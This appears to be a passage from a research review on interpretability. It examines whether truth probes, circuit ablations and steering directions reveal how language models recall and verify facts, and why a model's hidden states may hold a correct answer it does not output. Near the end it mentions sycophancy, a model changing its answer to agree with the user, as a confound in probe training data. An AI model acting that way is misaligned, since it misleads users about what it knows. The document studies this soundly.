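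To find out why, Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. They ran pairs of prompts whose correct ratings differed. They estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the rating to the receiving component's input, and kept the connections with the largest effects. They call the components that served both ratings and yes-no answers the Latent Evaluator. They identified it from tasks on grammar, sentence similarity, and whether one sentence follows from another, none of which mainly test stored facts.

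They then tested how much this evaluator contributes to factual tasks. For verification, they used CREAK, the set of true and false claims that Liu and colleagues also used. For generation, the model had to complete 300 sentences from PopQA, a set of factual questions, without seeing any candidate answers. They set the outputs of the evaluator's components to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random components of the same type. This table gives the results for the two models whose verification circuits they also traced.

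| | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the evaluator found in the CREAK circuit | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| Verification, intact model | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Verification, evaluator removed | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| Verification, random components removed | 76.8% | 48.0% |
| Completion, intact model | 60.3% | 44.7% |
| Completion, evaluator removed | 49.7% | 4.7% |
| Completion, random components removed | 62.9% | 3.4% |

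The circuit for judging claims overlaps heavily with the evaluator in Gemma and somewhat less in Qwen, where the overlap was as low as 36.0% in other versions of the analysis. Chance would give about 5% in either model. But removing the evaluator barely affected verification in either model, so a large overlap doesn't show that the model depends on the shared parts. Other components may have been able to do the same job, or the components that mattered may not have been among those removed. The ablations removed only seven components in Gemma and ten in Qwen, and the shares in the table must be fractions of larger numbers.

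In Gemma, the ablation instead hurt completion, which was 13 points lower than when random components were removed. The larger Gemma-3-27B lost a similar amount relative to its control, and its verification accuracy stayed at 82.5%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that some MLPs in the evaluator also help the Gemma models recall facts.

Removing random components from Qwen damaged completion as much as removing the evaluator did, so the loss isn't specific to the evaluator. With the evaluator removed, Qwen completed fewer than one in twenty facts but still judged 84% of claims correctly. Clues in the wording are unlikely to explain all of that accuracy, since the model that Onoe and colleagues trained on CREAK claims with the subjects' names removed reached only 67.3%.

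A single store can produce both 84% on verification and about 4% on completion, as the table of strengths shows, but it doesn't explain the effect of the ablation as easily. If completion fell from 44.7% to 4.7% because the store had weakened, verification of those facts should have dropped from about 97% to 85%, by the same calculation. Qwen's verification didn't drop at all. The ablation seems to have damaged something that matters more for generation than for verification. This could be a step after the store, such as turning an association into one name among thousands.

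However, the calculation applies only when both tests use the same facts, and these two used different ones. The claims in CREAK may concern better-known subjects, or they may depend on common sense that survives the damage. The result also varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the evaluator reduced accuracy on verification from 78.5% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing, and on completion from 62.7% to 5.7%.

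To show that the tasks have separate pathways, researchers would also need the opposite result, a model that can no longer verify facts but can still generate them. Gemma-3-12B came close on one test. When Feldhus and colleagues removed only the evaluator's three attention heads, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 63%, while completion hardly changed (60.3% to 60.0%). But accuracy on true-or-false claims fell only from 80.5% to 78.0%, so the heads probably help the model choose among listed options more than they help it recognise facts.

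These results best fit a shared store of facts that models access in partly different ways for generation and verification, but the evidence for separate steps comes mostly from one model. Feldhus and colleagues traced a circuit for verifying claims but none for completing facts, so the overlap between the two circuits is unknown. A decisive test would use the same facts for both tasks. One ablation would have to stop a model from generating "Paris" while it still accepted Paris as the answer and rejected Lyon, and another would have to stop it from judging those answers correctly while it still generated "Paris".

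## What a truth probe reads

A truth representation can explain a model's factual answers only if it is present when the model produces them and different kinds of claims share it. A probe's high accuracy on one dataset doesn't establish either condition. We also need to know how the signal it detects arises and whether a probe trained on one kind of claim works on others.

### Recall comes first

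Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that separating true statements from false ones helps a network predict text, because falsehoods tend to occur together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. Annotators had marked 2.09% of events in a collection of news articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this mark about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, since an event could get the same mark when an article correctly reports that it did not happen.

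To test the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens, which gave a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A sequence might pair France's capital with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects the error when "Rome" follows France's capital should become less sure of "British". If there are very many possible attributes, detecting such errors reduces the average loss on the last token by

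H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

where ρ is the share of true sequences. The saving is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model learned the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and then gave the correct attribute on over 99% of true sequences. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident when a sequence began with a false statement. So for thousands of batches, it recalled facts almost perfectly without a truth direction that a linear probe could find.

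A simplified version of the model shows how the separation can form. Attention adds together a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute:

subject's contribution = − subject + its correct attribute
attribute's contribution = + the subject it belongs to − attribute

If all the terms have the same strength, France and Paris contribute −France + Paris + France − Paris, which is zero. France and Rome contribute −France + Paris + Italy − Rome. If these four terms each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length 2.

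Normalisation then divides the hidden state by its total length. Suppose the rest of the hidden state also has length 2, is at right angles to these terms, and includes a component of size 1 that is the same in every sequence. After the division, that component is 1/2, or 0.50, in the true sequence and 1/√8, or 0.35, in the false one. A linear probe can use this difference, which did not exist before the division. The division also makes the scores for the next attribute smaller in the false sequence, so the model is less confident after a falsehood.

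In this model, recall produces the truth signal, so the signal can't have supplied "Paris". It affects later predictions by changing how confidently the model relies on its memory. "True" here means only that a pairing is frequent in the training data, so a common enough misconception would count as true.

Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on ordinary factual sentences, also learned the facts first and separated true from false later. The evidence from Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, is less direct. The correct ending of a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only imitated the errors in its prompt would behave the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one.

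### Evidence from the question and from the answer

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) investigated where a probe's signal comes from in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four datasets, and probes on their hidden states classified the answers as correct or incorrect. Luo and colleagues then tested how much each classification depended on the question.

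The attention-knockout test stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe used. A case was labeled question-anchored if this changed the probe's classification and answer-anchored if it did not. The token-patching test replaced the question's subject with the subject of another question, using only cases that the model had answered correctly. The answer-only test ran the model on its answer without any question.

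Patching changed the verdict more often in question-anchored cases. Removing the question also shifted the probe's probabilities substantially in those cases but barely changed them in answer-anchored cases. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had little effect.

The question-anchored signal fits the idea of a comparison. A probe can detect a wrong capital only if information about South Carolina reaches the answer's tokens. The answer-anchored signal must come from elsewhere. Some answers may repeat enough of the question that the probe doesn't need the question itself. For example, one answer in the paper names the state again by saying that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House. A probe might also detect features common in wrong answers, such as unfamiliar names.

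These pathways lead to the probe's output, not to the model's answer. Luo and colleagues blocked the question after the model had written its answer, and measured the effect on the probe. If the probe's output is answer-anchored, the model may still have used the question when answering. The two pathways are therefore not evidence for the separate prediction pathways that Casper proposed to explain query-probe disagreement.

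Sorting cases by whether the verdict flips also creates part of the contrast between the groups. A verdict flips only when the probability crosses 0.5. If the knockout lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the case counts as answer-anchored despite a fall of 0.35, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 makes a case question-anchored. Even if dependence on the question varied smoothly, this rule would produce two groups, and the question-anchored group would tend to show larger shifts. The patching and answer-only results are better evidence because they were not used to sort the cases. But all three tests disturb the same information from the question, so some agreement between them is expected.

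Luo and colleagues saw signs of two groups before sorting any cases. They multiplied each attention weight by how sensitive the probe's loss was to that weight, and the results for attention to the question clustered around two values, one near zero. But when a probe is confidently right, its loss barely responds to any small change, so some of the near-zero values may reflect the probe's confidence rather than its independence from the question.

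Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects, while answer-anchored cases were more often about obscure ones. The models also answered the question-anchored cases more accurately. Luo and colleagues conclude that the truth signal depends on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on the answer when it doesn't.

The sorting could also produce some of this pattern. If blocking the question usually makes the probe label an answer "incorrect", most flips will be from "correct" to "incorrect". The question-anchored group would then consist mainly of answers that the probe had first labeled "correct", and those are more often right. Comparing the two groups only on answers first labeled "correct" would remove this effect.

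The distinction has a practical use. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each kind of case and weighted the probes' outputs by an estimate of which kind applied. On a set of real search questions, this raised the AUC for Llama-3-8B from 0.702 with a single probe to 0.746, while combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.712. A single linear probe had therefore missed some of the available signal, which was one of the objections to inferring separate pathways from Liu and colleagues' results.

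### Recall without truth

A model can recall a real association and still give a false answer. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago", a city he has strong ties to. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls this an associated hallucination. If the model knows nothing about an obscure person and guesses that they were born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

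To separate the two kinds of error, the paper blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. It counted an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. The table gives the number of answers of each kind and how well two measures distinguished the errors from correct answers: a probe on the last token's hidden state, and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

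| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Probe AUC, associated errors | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Probe AUC, unassociated errors | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Popularity AUC, associated errors | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Popularity AUC, unassociated errors | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe. Much of the probe's success on those errors could therefore come from detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject. On associated errors, page views were useless and the probe was much weaker, but the probe still did better than chance, so the hidden states held some information about correctness beyond familiarity.

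A single overall score can hide this weakness because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. A probe that achieved both of its AUCs in the table would score about 0.89 on all errors together. Associated errors, the hard cases, are more common among popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so almost three in ten errors were associated. Among the least popular, the figures were 1% and 94%.

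The difficulty extends beyond small classifiers on hidden states. The paper also trained Llama itself to refuse questions it had answered wrongly, while still answering those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they were labeled. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does. The paper acknowledges that strong attention to the subject is therefore expected for these errors. But it also found that corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and the labeling did not use those tests.

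The probe's position may also matter. The paper's analysis uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. If the paper's probes also read that position, there was no written answer to compare with what the model recalled. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a written answer, which may help explain why it could reject "BMW" in the Volvo example.

### What happens when a claim is negated

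Negating a statement changes whether it is true but not how strongly the names in it are associated. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, even though Paris and France are a matching pair. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them on negated versions.

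From layer 4 on, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements their AUC was near zero in layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both affirmative and negated statements.

An AUC near zero means a probe has found a reliable signal, but not the intended one. A probe would produce these results if it detected whether the city and country belong together. A hidden state could have one number for that match and another for the truth of the whole statement.

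| Statement | Match | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 2 | −1 |

In the affirmative statements, match and truth always have the same sign. Subtracting the false affirmative statement's numbers from the true one's gives the direction (4, 2). Along this direction, "Paris is not in Australia" scores 4 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −6, while "Paris is not in France" scores 6, so the probe gets both wrong. If match varied between 1 and −1 and truth between 2 and −2, the scores would swap and the probe would get both right.

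Poulis and colleagues measured a similar change across the network's layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. In this model, a signal for matching names seems to form before a signal for whether the statement is true.

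*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint on small models, reports the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction estimated from affirmative statements alone had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction estimated from both forms reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the hidden states did contain information about whether those statements were true.

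More capable models may depend less on the form of the sentence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version, so some of the failures may come from the choice of layer.

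### From single facts to longer calculations

Some probes transfer to material that differs from their training statements in much more than wording. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on more complex material, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. The probes performed above chance on facts joined by "and" or "or", multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. On the exam questions, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on those questions. Probes that had learned only quirks of the simple statements should have done much worse.

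The probe's signal also helped select correct answers. Of the model's answers to trivia questions, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. As a control, Bao and colleagues trained probes on the same network with random weights. On one topic, these probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while probes on the trained model reached 1.0, so the signal came from what the model had learned.

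Transfer was much weaker when judging a claim required several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." These require the same kind of facts as the simple statements, but the model also has to count. A probe trained on this task reached an AUC of 0.82 on it. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on the same task, although it worked well on other two-city lists. The model could check a claim about two cities by comparing two facts, without keeping a count.

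The results for arithmetic were similar. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on equations with three. But a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities. The probes therefore transferred better to a new subject than to equations with more operations. The hidden states of correct and incorrect equations overlapped heavily for the longer calculations, so any linear probe had less signal to detect.

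These failures don't show that the model computed the answer and represented its truth in some other way. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's own answers, so we don't know whether it could do the longer calculations. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

### The same claim in a different context

The truth direction for a claim can change with the instruction that precedes it. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction turned nearly at right angles to the original in early and middle layers. Probes trained on the plain statements also became much less accurate at some layers. Differently worded instructions produced closely aligned directions, so asking for a verdict seems to matter more than the exact wording of the request. A model may therefore represent a claim differently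 when asked to verify it.

A probe's output should change when the surrounding text changes in a way that bears on the claim. Schouten and colleagues used school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. Before a proposed answer, they put relevant premises, such as that December falls in winter there. For Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises gave an average probability of 78% to answers the premises supported and 24% to answers they contradicted, compared with 50% when there were no premises.

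They then replaced the premises with unrelated statements or strings of random characters. On average, the unrelated statements moved the probe's probability 0.90 times as much as the relevant premises did, and the random characters moved it 1.04 times as much. Training a probe on text with premises lowered these figures to 0.58 and 0.52, but even that probe responded strongly to text that should have made no difference.

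The model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" had almost the same fault, with figures of 0.90 and 0.96. A query and a probe can therefore both be sensitive to irrelevant context, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that both respond only to truth.

Bao and colleagues found more stable results when they put five worked examples before exam questions. Making three of the examples false hardly changed the probes' performance. However, they compared true examples with false ones, whereas Schouten and colleagues compared irrelevant text with no text. The context still made a difference in Bao and colleagues' study, since adding examples of either kind generally improved the probes' accuracy.

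### Claims that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on the labels "true" and "false" has to place every statement somewhere between them, even if the model has no relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and trained separate probes for "true," "false" and "neither" on the hidden states of 16 models.

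"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" found a distinct signal for statements that are neither true nor false, and found that models do not represent true and false statements as exact opposites. Common probes that only separate true from false did not find a direction that transferred reliably, and they sometimes performed worse than asking the model. If false and unfamiliar statements produce different signals, a single line from true to false can't represent both properly.

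The usual labels make this problem hard to see because they don't record what the model knows. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe trained on such labels may capture the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's. If the false examples in its training set are less familiar to the model, the probe can score well by treating unfamiliar claims as false. Such a probe would resemble those that detected unassociated errors far better than associated ones.

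A single direction may not be enough to separate true claims from false ones, even when the claims have clear labels. Vicidomini compared the main direction that separates matched true and false statements with a full linear probe. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction had an AUC of 0.938, close to the probe's 0.989. On a mix of facts from two harder datasets, its AUC was 0.638, compared with 0.841 for the probe. The full probe can combine several signals that help with different kinds of claim, so its success doesn't imply that those signals share one direction.

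### What "the model's truth representation" can mean

"Internal representation of truth" can safely refer to information in the hidden states that separates true claims of a certain kind from false ones, at a particular layer and token and with a particular prompt. For simple facts in capable models, the evidence supports a somewhat broader meaning. In the middle and later layers, a common signal separates true claims from false ones, and it often still does so when the claims are negated or turned into questions. A general record of what is true would also have to distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that are merely associated with the subject, and it would have to be unaffected by irrelevant context. No signal found with current probes does both reliably.

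In the one-layer model, the truth signal forms when the network compares a claim with a fact it has already recalled, so the presence of the signal doesn't imply that the model uses it to choose an answer. In larger models, probes may detect the same kind of comparison, the familiarity of the subject, or clues in the answer itself. When a probe disagrees with the model's answer, the probe may therefore be detecting something other than truth, and the disagreement alone doesn't show that the answer came from a separate prediction pathway.

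## Does the output depend on the truth representation?

To test whether a model uses the truth information a probe detects, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

Most interventions on truth directions have tested a model's true-or-false judgments or its choices among listed options, rather than its ability to write a fact from memory. A model can lose most of one ability and keep another. Qwen2.5-7B still judged claims well after Feldhus and colleagues had destroyed most of its ability to complete them. A direction that controls true-or-false judgments may therefore play no part in recall.

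### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αr

Here r is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. Ablation projects the direction out, which leaves the hidden state with no component along it:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

This formula requires r to have length 1. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), steering with α = −5 gives (−2, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4), so both change only the first number.

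Steering tests whether a change along r is sufficient to change the model's verdict, such as making it call a false claim true. Ablation tests whether r is necessary at a given point in the network. If the model still answers correctly without r, r wasn't necessary there for those answers. Both tests can mislead, because a strong push in almost any direction changes some answers, and a model can still answer correctly after an ablation by using a copy of the information elsewhere.

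Projecting out a direction r also removes the average value along it, not just the difference between true and false statements. Suppose true statements average 5 along r and false ones average 3. Setting every value to zero removes both the difference of 2 and the overall average of 4. If higher values make later layers favor "true", this shifts every verdict towards "false". Replacing each value with 4 would erase the difference without this shift.

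Steering along random directions of the same length shows how many answers change from the disturbance alone. As a further control, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure how much steering raises the log probability of correct tokens and subtract the rise for random tokens. If the rises are 0.5 and 0.4, only 0.1 counts as an effect on truth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compares directions at strengths that equally disturb the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

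The strength of the push also matters for null results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from the hidden states, but pushes along its direction of up to 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length had no consistent effect. In one model, none of 1,000 answers became truthful at any strength tested, which puts the rate at which such pushes make answers truthful below about 0.3%, though this bound doesn't apply to stronger pushes.

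### True-or-false verdicts

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test in 2023. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied hidden states from the Toronto run, one at a time, into the Chicago run. This technique, called patching, shows which hidden states can move the model's answer towards "TRUE".

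Three groups of hidden states had this effect. They were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (after the model had read both the city and the country), and at the end of the prompt, where the verdict was already readable. Marks and Tegmark built truth directions from the hidden states at the end of the statement. Shifting hidden states along these directions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements worked better for this than the weights of a trained probe, although both classified statements about equally well.

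Later work found that more than one direction can control a model's verdict. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They used optimisation to search for directions that, when added, would turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements and, when removed, would turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones. They also aimed to leave replies to unrelated instructions unchanged.

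A cone is the set of all mixtures of such directions with no negative weights. In the three models with at least 7 billion parameters, removing a mixture drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone flipped 97% to 100% of correct answers. In the smallest model, Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27% with five.

The high rates don't show that five independent directions each control the verdict. If the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, two mixtures from the same five-dimensional cone have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the mixtures mostly point in roughly the same direction. The five dimensions don't look like separate pathways either. Removing one mixture leaves four dimensions intact, and if each could produce the right verdict on its own, the answer usually shouldn't have changed.

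The search may also have found something other than truth. For example, a direction that promotes the word "Yes" would meet both of the main goals. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish this direction from one that represents truth, because the correct answer would change while the statement's truth stayed the same.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a truth direction that other researchers had developed. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when judging factual statements, and the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing it at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the verdicts, while removing random features flipped about 1%. The direction therefore affects some verdicts, but more than 80% stayed the same without it. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues instead removed their directions at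 every layer and token, which makes it harder for a model to restore the information.

Tiwari and colleagues also asked which parts of the direction carry its effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the text. The probe's score is then roughly

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

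where w is the probe's direction. The table compares sets of 16 features out of 16,384. The shift is the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Verdicts flipped | Shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score, counting strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Aligned with the probe, and the verdict is sensitive to them | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
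| Verdict most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most closely aligned features had little effect on the verdict, partly because alignment doesn't measure strength. A feature can point almost exactly along the probe's direction but rarely be active. Removing these features took away 13.9% of the hidden state's length, compared with 5.7% for the set that flipped twice as many verdicts, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result.

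In a run with 800 statements, removing features that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity changed 86 verdicts from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This looks more like a higher threshold for answering "True" than a lost ability to distinguish true from false. Comparing the AUC of the logit margin before and after the ablation would show how much of that ability the model lost.

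### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the truth value (1 or −1) plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the truth value, so the best probe points along (1, −1). The averages for true and false statements differ only in the first number, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). If later layers use only the first number, shifting the hidden state by 1 along the mean difference changes that number by 1, while shifting it by 1 along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.71. The mean difference is therefore the better direction for steering, even though it is a less accurate probe because its score includes the noise.

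Sadeghi and Becker measured this trade-off in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how hidden states vary within the true and false groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much to correct for that variation. A smaller λ corrects more, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in steering for truthfulness, at the same level of side effects, the best probe direction changed the margin between a true answer and the strongest false one only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

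*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a related result for refusals, where refitting a probe on hidden states from before a normalisation step left its accuracy unchanged but halved its effect on the output. A probe's accuracy is therefore little guide to how much its direction influences the output, and the weak steering results in Kevin Liu's thesis may partly reflect a poor choice of direction.

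### Choosing among options

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for single units whose activity supported correct choices on two-option TruthfulQA questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 37 of these units to zero lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random units left it at 62.1%. Some of the model's correct choices therefore depend on very few units.

But the method selected units that favoured the correct option over the incorrect one, regardless of what those units represent. Accuracy also fell below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because the model followed common misconceptions once the units were suppressed, or because it sometimes failed to name an option. The effect was much smaller in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where suppressing 655 units lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.4%.

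Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, give the most detailed account of how a correct answer can be in the hidden states but missing from the output. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, just before the model named its option. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose.

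Each probe has one list of weights per answer option, and these lists together define a subspace. The probe's scores for the options serve as the hidden state's coordinates in that subspace. The same hidden state can have its highest coordinate for B in the knowledge subspace and for A in the prediction subspace. The model then answers A, while the knowledge probe picks B and is right if B is correct.

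The knowledge probe outperformed the models most on questions about misconceptions and social bias. On TruthfulQA, it was 19.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 21.3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On four of the five benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the model's.

Training labels may explain part of the knowledge probes' lead over Llama on bias questions. The correct answer is "undetermined" for about half the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. Llama chose that answer 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. A probe can learn from its labeled training examples that "undetermined" is often correct, but Llama had no such examples.

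### Two subspaces at an angle

Park and colleagues measured the average angle between the subspaces. On the three benchmarks where the probe and the model disagreed most, this angle rose from 60–80° in the middle layers to nearly 90° in the later layers, compared with an average of 88.7° for random subspaces.

They then compared this angle with the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model chose different options. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen. With so few benchmarks, the Qwen result could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

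Part of this correlation follows from how the probes are trained. If the model answers 91% of questions correctly, the two probes have the same label on 91% of their examples, so they tend to learn similar weights. If it answers 48% correctly, the labels differ on most examples. The angle should therefore grow with the model's error rate, however the model arrives at its answers.

Park and colleagues' intervention, KAPPA, gives more direct evidence. It looks for the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction coordinates equal the knowledge coordinates:

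h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(k − p)

The columns of P are the weights of the prediction probe, and k and p are the knowledge and prediction coordinates. In an example with one coordinate of each kind, a positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. The hidden state is (1, −1), the prediction weights are (2, 0) and the knowledge weights are (0, 1), so p is 2 and k is −1. KAPPA changes the hidden state to (−0.5, −1), which makes p equal to k and leaves the part that the knowledge probe uses unchanged.

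The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks, with the best result from changing one, three or six layers.

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama, BBQ (age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen, BBQ (age) | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
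| Qwen, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.3% |

KAPPA acts on something more abstract than the answer symbols. The prediction subspace was 65° to 70° from the output directions for those symbols. Subspaces from TruthfulQA, where the options were labelled with numbers, also raised agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ's age questions, where the options were labelled with letters. However, most transfers between benchmarks had little effect. If the only problem is a threshold offset, moving the cut-off on the logit margin would be a simpler fix.

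The results show that the output depends on the prediction coordinates. But KAPPA itself transfers the information from the knowledge subspace to the prediction subspace, so the results don't show that the model normally uses the knowledge coordinates. Writing in the coordinates of a randomly chosen option might change the answer just as effectively.

### Do two subspaces amount to two pathways?

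An angle between two subspaces doesn't show that either signal could exist without the other. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. A probe that uses only the first number is at 90° to one that uses only the second, but the two probes always give the same score.

Real hidden states have milder versions of this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of truth probes trained on different kinds of statement. An ordinary measure of the angle between directions explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, while a version that accounted for how hidden states vary explained 98%. Park and colleagues' second measure of similarity, which uses the hidden states, gave 0.4 to 0.8 for the two subspaces and at most about 0.2 for random ones, so the knowledge and prediction signals overlap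 more than their angle suggests.

Clearly distinct signals could still come from one computation. The network might retrieve an answer once, then write it in one direction and a mix of that answer and a popular misconception in another. A test for separate pathways would need one disruption to earlier components that degrades the prediction coordinates but leaves the knowledge coordinates accurate, and another that does the reverse.

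Park and colleagues' results fit what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment. Misalignment could arise if a model has two pathways or if it has one pathway that splits near the end.

### Scores for correct and incorrect answers

Ying and colleagues tested truth directions on factual questions without listing any options. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 SimpleQA questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering Llama-3.1-8B changed

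log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions that worked for only one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. A general direction that worked across all domains lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

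Another possible explanation is that the training data for the general direction included examples of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A direction specific to sycophancy made the scores even worse than the general one did, so a general direction trained only on factual statements might have done better.

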